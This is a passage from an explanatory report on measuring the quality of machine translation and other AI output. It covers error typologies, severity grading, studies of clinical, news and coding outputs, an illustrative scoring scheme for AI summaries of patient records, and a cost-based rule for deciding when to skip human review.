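MQM scores have a similar weakness. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish* (Ray, Kats and colleagues, 2025), three medical translators scored GPT-4o and human translations of 20 sets of instructions. The averages differed by 1.6 points out of 100, and the researchers had decided to treat scores within five points of each other as equivalent. If the study used MQM's raw scale and default multipliers, five points equal 50 penalty points per 1,000 words, so one translation could have two more critical errors per 1,000 words than another and still count as equivalent.

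### Whether readers understand

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) came closest to a comprehension test. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care read 20 common instructions that Google Translate had put into their native language, then explained each one in English. The translations kept the original meaning in 82.5% of cases, ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian. One Armenian translation replaced ibuprofen with "anti-tank missile" in an instruction about treating pain.

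The volunteers also rated the translations, giving an average of 4.3 out of 5 for meaning even though more than one instruction in six had lost its meaning. The ratings were better for comparing languages. They put the seven languages in the same order as the explanations did, except for Vietnamese. A buyer could therefore use such ratings to see that Armenian needs more work than Spanish, but would need a comprehension test to find out how much readers understand at a rating of 4.3.

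Real patients would probably have understood less than the volunteers, who had lived in the United States for 23 years on average and all spoke English well. Some languages, including Korean, had only two volunteers.

In a later study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) asked linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to rate 20 texts in six languages. Each text had a raw GPT-4o version, a post-edited version and a human translation. The evaluators preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the human translation 28.4%. Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, and translating from scratch took 16.8.

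The Somali results are less reassuring. The raw output was poor, yet post-editors spent only 3.9 minutes on each text, compared with 21 minutes for a translation from scratch. Linguists rated the edited texts below the human translations for completeness and fluency, so the editors may have left errors in. The caregivers' opinions are valuable because they know what families struggle with, but the study did not test whether caregivers understood when to bring a child back to hospital.

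### Using questions instead of readers

Testing real readers is slow, so researchers have tried to automate comprehension tests. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, designed one for people who can read only the source text:

1. Language models list the facts in a source sentence and write questions about them.
2. Google Translate puts the translation back into the source language.
3. A language model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
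4. A program measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

For the cough syrup leaflet, the answer to a question about the dose would be "5 ml" based on the source and "5 teaspoons" based on the translation. The buyer could see the problem without knowing any MQM categories.

Ki and colleagues first tried the method on COVID-19 texts with deliberate errors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers' similarity averaged 0.82 when the translation had spelling mistakes and 0.50 when the meaning of a word or phrase had been changed. They then used medical translations in which professionals had marked real errors with MQM. The method matched the human ratings at least as well as other quality estimation software did, and simulated decisions to accept or reject a translation were more accurate with it.

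Averaging the answers, like averaging penalty points, can hide a serious error. If nine answers match and the tenth gives the wrong dose, the translation may still score about 0.9, so a buyer should look at every mismatch. Back-translation can also introduce new errors or hide existing ones.

Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, used questions to predict which of two English translations of a passage from a novel experts would prefer. With a human reference translation, their best version was right for 65.0% of 180 pairs, only five pairs more than COMET (62.2%). Guessing would get half right. On a second set of novels, without references, a language model that marked errors in the style of MQM did better than the questions.

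The two approaches partly measure the same thing. Question sets whose answers covered more of the errors experts had marked with MQM also tended to predict the experts' preferences better. The method failed when no question covered the error, or when the model gave an answer the text did not support. A language model may also guess the intended meaning of a garbled sentence better than a worried patient would, so good answers from a model don't guarantee that people will understand the text.

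### Deciding whether to hand over a translation

A doctor who cannot read Chinese may have to decide whether a Chinese translation is safe to give a patient. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested two aids for this decision with 65 physicians. The physicians judged Google's translations of 28 sentences from discharge instructions, first without help and then with either a quality estimation label or a back-translation. Bilingual physicians had already decided which translations were adequate and how much harm each could do.

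On the main measure, a correct decision added points in proportion to the physician's confidence and a wrong one subtracted them, on a scale from −100 to 100. With quality estimation, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. But for the most harmful translations, physicians did much better with back-translation.

| Content of the sentence | Risk from the translation | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality estimation |
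|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The labels explain part of the difference. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, the software put only two in its lowest category. It labelled two others as consistent with the source and five as keeping most of the source's meaning. A sentence that has lost only the word "not" could fairly receive that last label. The physicians nevertheless had more confidence in quality estimation than in back-translation.

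Back-translation may just have made physicians more suspicious of all translations. They did worse with it than with quality estimation when the translation was adequate, and a physician who rejected everything would have caught every dangerous sentence. Whether false alarms matter depends on the alternative to using the translation. The pump maker could accept many of them in the chapter on pressure, where rejecting a sentence only means calling a translator.

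### Whether readers act correctly

Task tests are rarer, but they can be simple. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), participants saw a Spanish message with an English translation and chose which of two pictures matched it. They also rated the translation and their confidence in their choice, so one can check whether people who trusted a translation had understood it. The pump maker could show mechanics a translated step and two drawings, one with the valve open and one with it closed.

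In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu found that a new machine translation system on eBay increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. This is good evidence that translation changed what people did. But someone buying a camera can look at the photographs and needs to understand only a few words of the description. Someone following translated instructions to repair the camera may need a better translation.

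### Why there is so little data on harm

Hardly any research connects translation scores to recorded harm. Elaine Khoong, who worked on the 2019 study and the later ChatGPT-4 study, says in UCSF Action Research Center's *Five Questions about Machine Translation, with Elaine Khoong, MD, MS* that no studies yet show an effect on the quality of care.

Such studies would have to be large. Suppose 10% of patients return to hospital within a month and poor translations raise this to 12%. Researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the studies above used 100 sets of instructions or fewer.

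Hospital records also miss many misunderstandings. A patient who takes 5 teaspoons of cough syrup because of a mistranslated leaflet has no reason to report a translation error. Her doctor may write that she ignored the instructions. In a 2019 survey, a British mental health advocate described using Google Translate to explain the rights of detained patients. An interpreter later told the advocate that the text was almost unintelligible. Otherwise, the advocate might have kept using Google Translate.

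Successful translations go unrecorded too, so a list of known incidents can't show how often machine translation causes harm. It also can't show what would have happened without a translation. Khoong points out that the usual alternative is instructions in English, and cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Poor communication also harms people. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, recounts a BBC finding that interpreting problems contributed to at least 80 cases of babies dying or suffering serious brain injuries in England between 2018 and 2022.

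### Translation outside any quality process

Many machine translations never receive a score. In early 2024, Lucas Nunes Vieira of the University of Bristol surveyed 2,520 British professionals in health and social care, legal and emergency services, and the police. *AI Translation in UK Public Services*, from the Chartered Institute of Linguists, reports that 33% had used machine translation at work, most often to talk to someone in the same room. Over half used personal devices. For 72% of respondents, workplace training had never mentioned machine translation.

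Users were highly satisfied with the tools, and most felt at least somewhat confident about using them. Both are weak evidence of translation quality, because people who need a translation usually can't check it. They may have been satisfied only because the conversation seemed to go well.

Some uses were fairly safe, such as asking patients what they want to eat, although even that could lead to a question about allergies. Vieira, in *AI Translation in Critical Services*, also quotes staff who used machine translation for consent forms, medicine doses and the transfer of foreign medical records into NHS files. Transferring records is particularly risky because a mistake could affect treatment years later, when nobody remembers that a machine translated the record.

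Staff often had practical reasons for not using an interpreter. One emergency doctor said it could take ten minutes to find a cordless handset to call one. Others had booked interpreters who never turned up. An error tolerance doesn't help in these situations because there is no specification and no evaluator. A hospital would probably prevent more mistakes by making interpreters easier to reach.

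### Two incidents

Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old boy, died in England in 2020 from an illness that the coroner found was caused by prolonged exposure to mould in his home. Wang reports that a doctor had earlier used Google Translate, instead of a telephone interpreter, to tell the family to go to hospital if Awaab struggled to breathe again. The coroner concluded that the family should have received clear instructions through an appropriate translator.

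Sorting by the harm a mistake could cause would have caught the problem, because misunderstanding that instruction could be fatal and the mother had limited English. The interpreter could then have asked the parents to explain in their own words when they would go to hospital. Doctors call this comprehension test "teach-back", and it takes about a minute.

In the other case, the Australian government used Google Translate for COVID-19 messages to multicultural communities, as ABC News reported in November 2020. A tweet that was supposed to offer Chinese speakers "Information in your language" instead said something like "Use your language supplied information". One Chinese reader could have caught this before publication, even without seeing the English.

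The mistake was obvious to anyone who could read Chinese, which helps explain why it reached the news. Even readers who know the language can miss a fluent mistake, like the missing "not" in the cough syrup leaflet. CIOL describes a real example from research on machine-translated cancer information, in which "Don't stay at home if you develop a fever" became "Do stay at home".

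## Applying error grading to other AI outputs

A hospital that checks machine-translated discharge instructions may also use AI to write consultation notes, answer patients' emails and summarise records. Newsrooms, software firms and offices also have to decide whether AI output is good enough to use. People in several of these fields now grade it by the kind of error, how serious the error is, or whether a professional would accept the result. Most seem to have developed their methods without looking at how translation is assessed.

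### What researchers borrowed from translation

Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Déjà Vu* that people who test multilingual language models face problems that machine translation researchers have worked on for decades. They tried several practices from that field on chatbots.

Translation researchers prefer to test systems on text that people wrote in the language being tested, because translated text has peculiarities that can distort the results. Kreutzer and colleagues took prompts in five languages, machine-translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o judge how two small models, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, answered both versions. Aya's lead in win rate was 0.18 with the original prompts and 0.32 with the translated ones.

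They also tested whether differences between models were larger than chance would produce. When they compared Aya with a third model, Qwen2.5, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a real difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. A firm choosing a chatbot for Chinese customers might therefore need more than 300 comparisons to tell which model is better.

Preferences are a weak guide to whether an answer is usable. A person who prefers one answer may have found both excellent or both useless. Ties are also becoming more common. In Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, they rose from 29% to 40% in the six main languages between 2023 and 2024. Software doesn't solve the problem, since four language models that judged pairs of answers in 18 languages agreed only weakly with users (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 to 0.28).

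Kreutzer and colleagues therefore recommend studying the errors themselves, and give MQM and critical error detection as examples. Their own experiments use win rates and test scores, however, so they have borrowed translation assessment's statistics and reporting practices more than its penalty points. They also warn that some methods may not transfer, because the criteria for judging a chatbot's answer to an open question are less clearly defined than those for judging a translation.

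### Invented and missing content in clinical notes

A method much closer to MQM came from medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) examined 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations, mostly mock ones with family doctors. They recruited 50 doctors and had two compare each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

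The doctors marked a hallucination where the transcript did not support a sentence in the note, and an omission where the note left out something clinically relevant. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All other errors were minor.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
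| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. That is true of individual errors, but the average note had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The top row makes omissions look rarer than they were because its two percentages have different bases. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would miss about three quarters of the errors that could change a patient's treatment.

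Three in ten hallucinations were negations, in which the note denied a relevant fact. This is the same kind of error as the missing "not" in the cough syrup leaflet.

The error counts helped the developers improve their prompts. One revision reduced major hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. Having the model list the facts before it wrote the note raised major hallucinations from four to 25. The developers might have kept this change, which sounded sensible, if doctors had not marked the errors.

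The version with the fewest major omissions had none in 25 notes. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% of notes. The developers had also compared prompts on the same consultations, so the final prompt may do less well on new patients. The developers all worked for Tortus AI, which had such prompts in its product.

The severity scale comes from medical device certification. For major errors, Asgari and colleagues also rated the possible harm on five levels, from minor to catastrophic, and combined that rating with the likelihood of the error. They reject BLEU, a machine translation measure, because it compares surface wording. Their method seems to resemble MQM because the tasks are similar. Both kinds of evaluator have a source, a new text that should agree with it, and a reader who may act on the new text alone.

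Their likelihood scale needs careful interpretation in a large hospital. Errors that occur in less than 1% of cases count as "very low" likelihood, but a hospital that produces 100,000 notes a year could have almost 1,000 notes with such an error.

Other medical researchers use similar categories. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* sorts the errors in summaries of 100 emergency visits into inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. On average, individual errors had a low potential for harm.

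### Graded news answers

Journalists have graded AI answers on a larger scale. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues.

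In all, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Significant issues were most often with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

These labels could confuse someone who knows MQM. In translation, accuracy means agreement with the source text. In the news study, it means agreement with the facts. The study's nearest match to translation accuracy is sourcing, which covers whether the cited source supports the answer. An answer can therefore be true but badly sourced, or faithful to a source that is wrong.

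The study rated whole answers, so an answer could be marked as having a significant issue for either a false death toll or the lack of any source. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of the next assistant, mainly because 72% had significant sourcing issues. Someone who wants to know which countries are hosting the World Cup may not mind a missing link, but a journalist who wants to quote the answer will. The study doesn't provide separate pass marks for these two uses, though readers could work out their own from the ratings by criterion.

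The questions also varied in difficulty. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about the number of World Cup host countries had a significant issue, compared with 47% for the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war. A news app could use such figures to send questions about fast-moving stories to an editor and let an assistant answer those about simple, stable facts.

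The study partly repeated an earlier BBC test of the same four assistants. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The study's answers date from May and June 2025, so current assistants may do considerably better.

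The evaluators knew the news well, but their employers compete with AI assistants for readers, so ratings from some people outside the broadcasters would be a useful check. The method developed from the BBC's earlier study and uses journalistic criteria, with no sign that it drew on translation assessment. A companion toolkit from the EBU and BBC is closer to an error typology, with narrower error types such as unverifiable sourcing claims and over-confident tone.

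### Office work, freelance projects and code

Many office tasks have no source text to compare the result with, and two good answers can look quite different. Evaluators can still ask professionals whether the work is acceptable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, collected tasks from people in 44 occupations with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, experts ranked unlabelled results from a person and a model. A comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

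Work that loses to an expert's can still be usable, so the researchers asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was on the tasks where it had lost.

| Grade | Meaning | Approximate share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the person did better | 48% |
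| Model better | The new grader disagreed with the original ranking | 23% |

The second evaluator judged about seven in ten of GPT-5's apparent failures to be usable. The grades resemble MQM's severity levels, but they apply to a whole piece of work instead of a single error, so an editor would still need to know which cell in a spreadsheet was wrong.

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If all the work that won or tied was fit for use, at most about 18% of its output was unfit and at most about 2% was catastrophic. But the researchers graded only the losses for severity. An AI report could beat a poor human report and still contain a dangerous error, so a buyer should have experts grade some of the winning work too.

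*GDPval* also shows that checking and redoing the model's work can take up most of the time it saves. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes per task on average. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing GPT-5's work and redoes the task whenever that work isn't judged better than an expert's, the average comes to about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the expert alone. The calculation leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors that the expert misses.

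The quality of the specification also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data and how to format the result. GPT-5's work got worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A firm that leaves requirements out of its instructions may blame the model for not meeting them.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often an AI agent's work on real paid freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects at launch, and agents have improved a great deal since then. A client would also want to know how far the other projects fall short, because some may need ten minutes of correction and others may be useless.

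FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept an AI-written change into the project's code. This is a good test of fitness for purpose because the maintainer has to look after the code afterwards. But a single score doesn't distinguish a change that breaks the project's naming rules from one with a security flaw that would let a burglar open customers' doors.

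The methods developed in these fields cover different parts of what a translation evaluator does.

| Output | Types of error | Severity | What counts as acceptable | Apparent origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual chatbot answers (Kreutzer and colleagues) | Recommended, not applied | Recommended, not applied | No fixed limit | Machine translation |
| Clinical notes (Asgari and colleagues) | Hallucinations and omissions, with subtypes | Minor or major, then a harm scale | Risk from harm and likelihood | Medical devices |
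| News answers (EBU and BBC) | Five criteria | None, some or significant | No fixed limit | Journalism |
| Office tasks (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Reasons for losing | Four grades, for losses only | As good as an expert's work, or at least usable | Comparison by professionals |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | Not part of the main score | Not part of the main score | At least as good as a professional's work | Paid client work |
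| Code (FrontierCode 2.0) | Not part of the main score | Not part of the main score | A maintainer would merge it | Software review |

The clinical method is most similar to MQM. The benchmarks for freelance work and code better represent the final decision, which a list of errors can miss.

### Errors that doctors leave in

A doctor who edits an AI-drafted reply to a patient does much the same job as a post-editor. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the drafts before sending them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

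On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy and 75% thought they were safe to use. The doctors may have missed errors partly because they anchored to the draft's wording, as post-editors do. The experiment was small, and it did not test how many errors the doctors would have made writing their own replies. But it is strong evidence against releasing such drafts on the assumption that a doctor will catch the mistakes.

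Researchers often measure doctors' corrections to AI-drafted replies much as translation researchers measure corrections to translations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such replies and lists edit distance, a count of changes to the text, among the common measures. Clinicians in live trials had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. As with translations, these counts don't show whether an edit removed a dangerous instruction or a stiff greeting.

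Data on edits can also leave out the worst drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. If they ignored the poor ones, the edited drafts would look better than the system's output as a whole. The software also drafted replies to many messages that were never answered, which gave staff more to read with no benefit.

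A different method is to compare every draft with what the doctor wrote. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers there did this with 146,000 conversations involving 10,105 patients. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. This method includes drafts that doctors would have ignored, but a draft can differ from the doctor's reply and still be right.

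Family doctors who use AI to write consultation notes report similar errors and uneven checking. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British users, 44% found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. About 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, but 16% corrected a tenth or less. Half considered the errors insignificant or minor, though they could only judge the errors they had noticed.

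### Code changes that developers later undo

Software firms can track their output for longer than most translation buyers can. If a change causes trouble, a developer can revert it, which restores the earlier code and leaves a record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at a company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of changes they merged.

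By April 2026, output per developer had nearly doubled and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did fixes after merging. This is encouraging, since a lot of bad code would probably have caused more reverts.

Meanwhile, each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The revert rate reflects only faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so a security hole could stay in the code for years without affecting it. And if developers merge more changes, even a flat revert rate means more reverts in total.

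He and colleagues could not assign AI use at random, and the company was unusually well prepared to use AI, so other firms may get different results. But any firm can count reverts. It should also have someone carefully review a random sample of the changes that nobody reverted, just as a translation buyer should have someone reread segments that the post-editor left unchanged.

### A scheme for summaries of patient records

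Suppose a hospital wants AI to summarise the records of patients who are about to see a specialist. The translation method suits this task because an evaluator can check the summary against its source. Much AI advice has no such source, and neither do the actions of AI agents. The scheme below is illustrative, and a hospital would have to test the limits it sets before relying on them.

| Part | Choice for patient summaries | Does it transfer from translation? |
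|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reader, purpose and a list of facts to include | The form transfers; the list is new |
| Error types | Invention, distortion, omission, timing, presentation | Partly; timing is new |
| Severity levels | Neutral, minor, major, critical | The levels transfer; their clinical meaning is new |
| Penalty points | 0, 1, 5 and 25 | Directly, as a starting point |
| Unit | One whole summary instead of 1,000 words | New |
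| Tolerance | Up to three points per summary, plus limits for the batch | New |
| Sample | 300 random summaries | The statistics transfer; the groups to sample are new |
| Judges | Two clinicians, with a third for disagreements | The procedure transfers; the qualifications are new |
| Monitoring | Corrections, spot checks and incident reports | Mostly directly |

The specification states that a hospital specialist will read the summary just before an appointment to get an overview of the patient. The summary must begin with serious allergies, then list current illnesses, current medicines with doses, important past events, and any outstanding tests or treatments. It must not suggest a diagnosis that no clinician has recorded. The specialist must open the full record before prescribing.

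Evaluators can check a summary for omissions against the list of required facts, as they check a translation against its source text. A translator must normally carry over everything, so an evaluator can treat any missing sentence as an omission. A summary has to leave out most of the record, so without the list, two doctors could disagree about whether a missing fact is an omission because they disagree about what a summary is for.

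### Error types and severity for summaries

The five error types are as follows:

- Invention: the record does not support the statement. This includes a cause that the AI has guessed.
- Distortion: the record has the fact, but the summary changes it, for instance by reversing a "not" or altering a dose.
- Omission: a fact on the required list is missing.
- Timing: the summary presents something old as current, or something planned as done.
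- Presentation: the content is right, but its order or wording makes it hard to use.

Timing errors have their own type because records accumulate over years. A file may contain one medicine list from 2021 and another from last week, and a summary can copy the old one perfectly. An evaluator who only checked whether each statement appeared in the record would find no error.

The severity definitions build on the test that Asgari and colleagues used for major errors:

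- Neutral: the evaluator would merely have put it differently, or the mistake was already in the record. The hospital should still correct the record.
- Minor: the error may slow the specialist down but could not change the diagnosis or treatment.
- Major: it could change the diagnosis or treatment if nobody noticed it.
- Critical: it could do so in a way that leads to death, severe injury or lasting harm.

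Evaluators should grade each error as if the specialist will not notice it, because the doctors in Biro's experiment missed most of the faulty drafts. They should not call a wrong dose minor, even if they think any doctor would see it. If an error is very obvious, they can record that separately.

### One summary, scored

Here is an invented extract with the relevant facts from a patient's record:

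> Woman, 71. Severe allergy to penicillin. Atrial fibrillation. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. Ibuprofen stopped in March after a stomach bleed. Arthritis in the left knee. Kidney blood test abnormal in June; repeat test not yet done.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat, and apixaban is a medicine that reduces blood clotting. The AI writes:

> 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and arthritis in the right knee. Her father had a stroke. She takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day and ibuprofen. Kidney blood test done in June. Severe allergy to penicillin.

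The specialist is a heart doctor who wants an overview before a routine appointment. Two evaluators might agree on these marks:

| Error | Type | Severity | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen appears as a current medicine | Timing | Critical | 25 | A doctor who continued it alongside apixaban could cause another serious bleed |
| The abnormal result and the outstanding repeat test are missing | Omission | Major | 5 | The specialist may think the kidneys need no further attention |
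| "Right knee" for "left knee" | Distortion | Minor | 1 | It would not affect this appointment |
| "Her father had a stroke" | Invention | Minor | 1 | It would not change her treatment today |
| The allergy comes last instead of first | Presentation | Minor | 1 | The specialist can still find it in a short summary |

The total is 33 points, so the summary fails. Naming the wrong knee would be a critical error if the reader were a surgeon about to operate. The invented stroke would also deserve a more severe grade if the hospital stored summaries in the record, because another doctor could later treat it as family history.

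If the AI corrected only the ibuprofen and the kidney test, the summary would have three points and just pass, but it would still contain two false statements. A hospital that finds this unacceptable can set a separate limit of zero for invented statements, just as the pump maker might set a separate limit for major errors.

### The unit that replaces 1,000 words

Translation evaluators usually divide penalty points by the number of words in the source. If this patient's full record has 40,000 words, the summary would have 0.8 points per 1,000 words and a raw score of 99.9. It would easily pass even the legal tolerance of 5, although the patient could still have another stomach bleed.

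Basing the score on the summary's word count doesn't work either. The summary has 36 words, so its raw score would be about 8. If the AI added 300 words of correct but useless detail, the score would rise to about 90, even though the same five errors would remain and be harder to find.

The scheme scores each summary as one unit, because a specialist reads it as a whole and makes decisions about one patient. The limit of three penalty points applies whatever the summary's length, but the specification should also set a maximum length. A major error adds five points, so any summary with a major or critical error fails. The much-disputed choice between 10 and 25 points for a critical error therefore doesn't affect whether a summary passes.

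A short text causes less trouble here than in translation sampling. Gladkoff and colleagues warn that scores from fewer than 250 words are very uncertain, but that uncertainty comes from reading a small part of a longer text. Their correction for samples that make up much of a document multiplies the margin by:

> √((N − n) ÷ (N − 1))

Here N is the length of the whole text and n is the length of the sample. When an evaluator reads the whole summary, n equals N and the sampling margin is zero. The evaluator may still make mistakes, and one summary is very poor evidence about the AI system that wrote it.

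### A tolerance for the system

The hospital needs a second limit, on the share of summaries that fail, to decide whether to use the system. It might require 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of summaries contain a critical error and fewer than 5% contain a major or critical one. The system would meet this standard if evaluators checked 300 randomly chosen summaries and found no critical errors and at most eight summaries with a major error.

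A good system could still fail this test. If 2% of its summaries truly had a major error and none had a critical one, it would fail about 15% of the time. The hospital could lower that chance by checking more summaries, but it would have to pay for the extra evaluation.

Asgari and colleagues found 370 major errors in 450 notes, which suggests that the 5% limit is hard to meet. If the errors were spread at random, about 56% of the notes would have had at least one. The best version made two major errors in 25 notes, so up to 8% of its notes had one, which is still above the limit. Newer models may do better, but the hospital has to test the one it plans to use.

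A system that passes could still make a critical error in nearly 500 of the 50,000 summaries it produces each year. The specification therefore requires the specialist to open the record before prescribing. Without this rule, the hospital would need a much stricter limit and a much larger sample.

The 300 summaries should come from all the clinics that will use the system. The hospital should also check extra summaries of long and complicated records and report those results separately, because a good average from healthy patients with short records would be of little use to a kidney specialist. About a third of the users in *Ambient AI in primary care* said that patients with complex histories led to more errors in their consultation notes.

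### Judges and monitoring

The evaluators need to know the specialty well enough to recognise that ibuprofen is dangerous for this patient. Deschepper notes in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that automated metrics often capture clinical relevance and safety poorly. Software can help trace each statement to the record, but the hospital should first test it on known errors.

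Two clinicians should read the record and list the required facts before they see the summary. They then mark errors independently, and a senior clinician settles any disagreement that affects the result. If each clinician spends 20 minutes per summary, checking 300 summaries takes the two of them 200 hours in total, but the hospital needs to do this only before launch and after major changes.

The hospital should also slip some summaries with known errors into the evaluators' work. If the evaluators noticed only one critical error in three, as the doctors in Biro's experiment did with faulty drafts, finding none in 300 summaries would rule out only critical error rates above about 3%. The evaluators ought to do better than the doctors because they have more time and are looking for errors, but the hospital can use the known errors to check.

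After launch, the software can record what specialists correct, how long they spend on each summary and whether they open the full record. Corrections can reveal repeated errors, such as listing old medicines. Since a fall in corrections may only mean that specialists are checking less, two clinicians should keep evaluating 20 random summaries a week, including some that nobody edited.

Staff also need an easy way to report an error that affected a patient. The hospital should keep the original version of each summary along with any edits, so that someone can look up what it contained at the time. If the model or prompt changes, the count of 300 starts again, as it does with a new translation engine.

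## Deciding which AI outputs the method can clear

In the hospital's scheme for patient summaries, a specialist still has to open the full record before prescribing. Many organisations want to go further and release AI output that nobody has read. Whether that is sensible depends on how the likely harm from a mistake compares with the effort of a review, and on whether the quality of past outputs predicts the quality of the next one. Past quality is a good predictor more often for translations than for legal advice or an AI agent's actions.

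### A release rule

The comparison needs four numbers:

- p is the chance that an output contains a critical error.
- L is the loss if that error gets out.
- d is the share of critical errors that a review catches.
- c is the cost of reviewing one output.

Without a review, the firm expects to lose p × L per output. With one, it pays c and still expects to lose p × (1 − d) × L through errors that the reviewer misses. Skipping the review is therefore cheaper when:

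> p × d × L < c

Suppose a review costs €20 and catches 70% of critical errors, and one output in 1,000 contains such an error. Skipping the review is cheaper if a critical error costs less than 20 ÷ (0.001 × 0.7), or about €28,600.

Few firms know p that precisely. If the only evidence is 300 documents without a critical error, the rule of three means that p may be as high as 0.01, and the limit falls to about €2,860. The AI system may be equally good in both cases, since the tenfold difference comes only from how much the firm knows about it. Using the upper bound for p is cautious, but a firm that took the 300 documents to mean p = 0 would conclude that it never had to review anything.

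Better evidence is expensive. To justify skipping reviews when a critical error costs €28,600, evaluators would have to find no critical errors in about 3,000 documents. Checking those documents at €20 each would cost about €60,000. Each document the firm then releases without review saves it less than €20, so it has to release more than 3,000 further documents to recover that cost. A firm that sends out 500 contracts a year should keep reviewing them.

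Factories have a similar rule. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed a threshold for the share of defective parts in a delivery. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives it as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. Below that share, a factory should inspect nothing, and above it, everything. Inspecting only some parts makes no sense under this rule, because if one part is worth inspecting, so is the next. The chapters of a pump manual differ more than identical bolts do, so the pump maker should apply the release rule to each chapter separately.

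Deming's rule also rests on assumptions that AI output rarely meets. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists four, including that the factory tests every finished product and that the test fails whenever a part is defective. Under these assumptions, a defective part leads to a repair but never reaches a customer, whereas a letter written by AI usually goes straight to its reader. Papadakis, an inspection specialist in manufacturing, adds that the factory must monitor its process continuously and keep out any batch made while the process was out of control. Following the rule saved money in the manufacturing cases he analysed, but in several of them the process never became good enough for the factory to stop inspecting everything. A hospital may likewise have to keep checking every AI summary.

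### What a review catches

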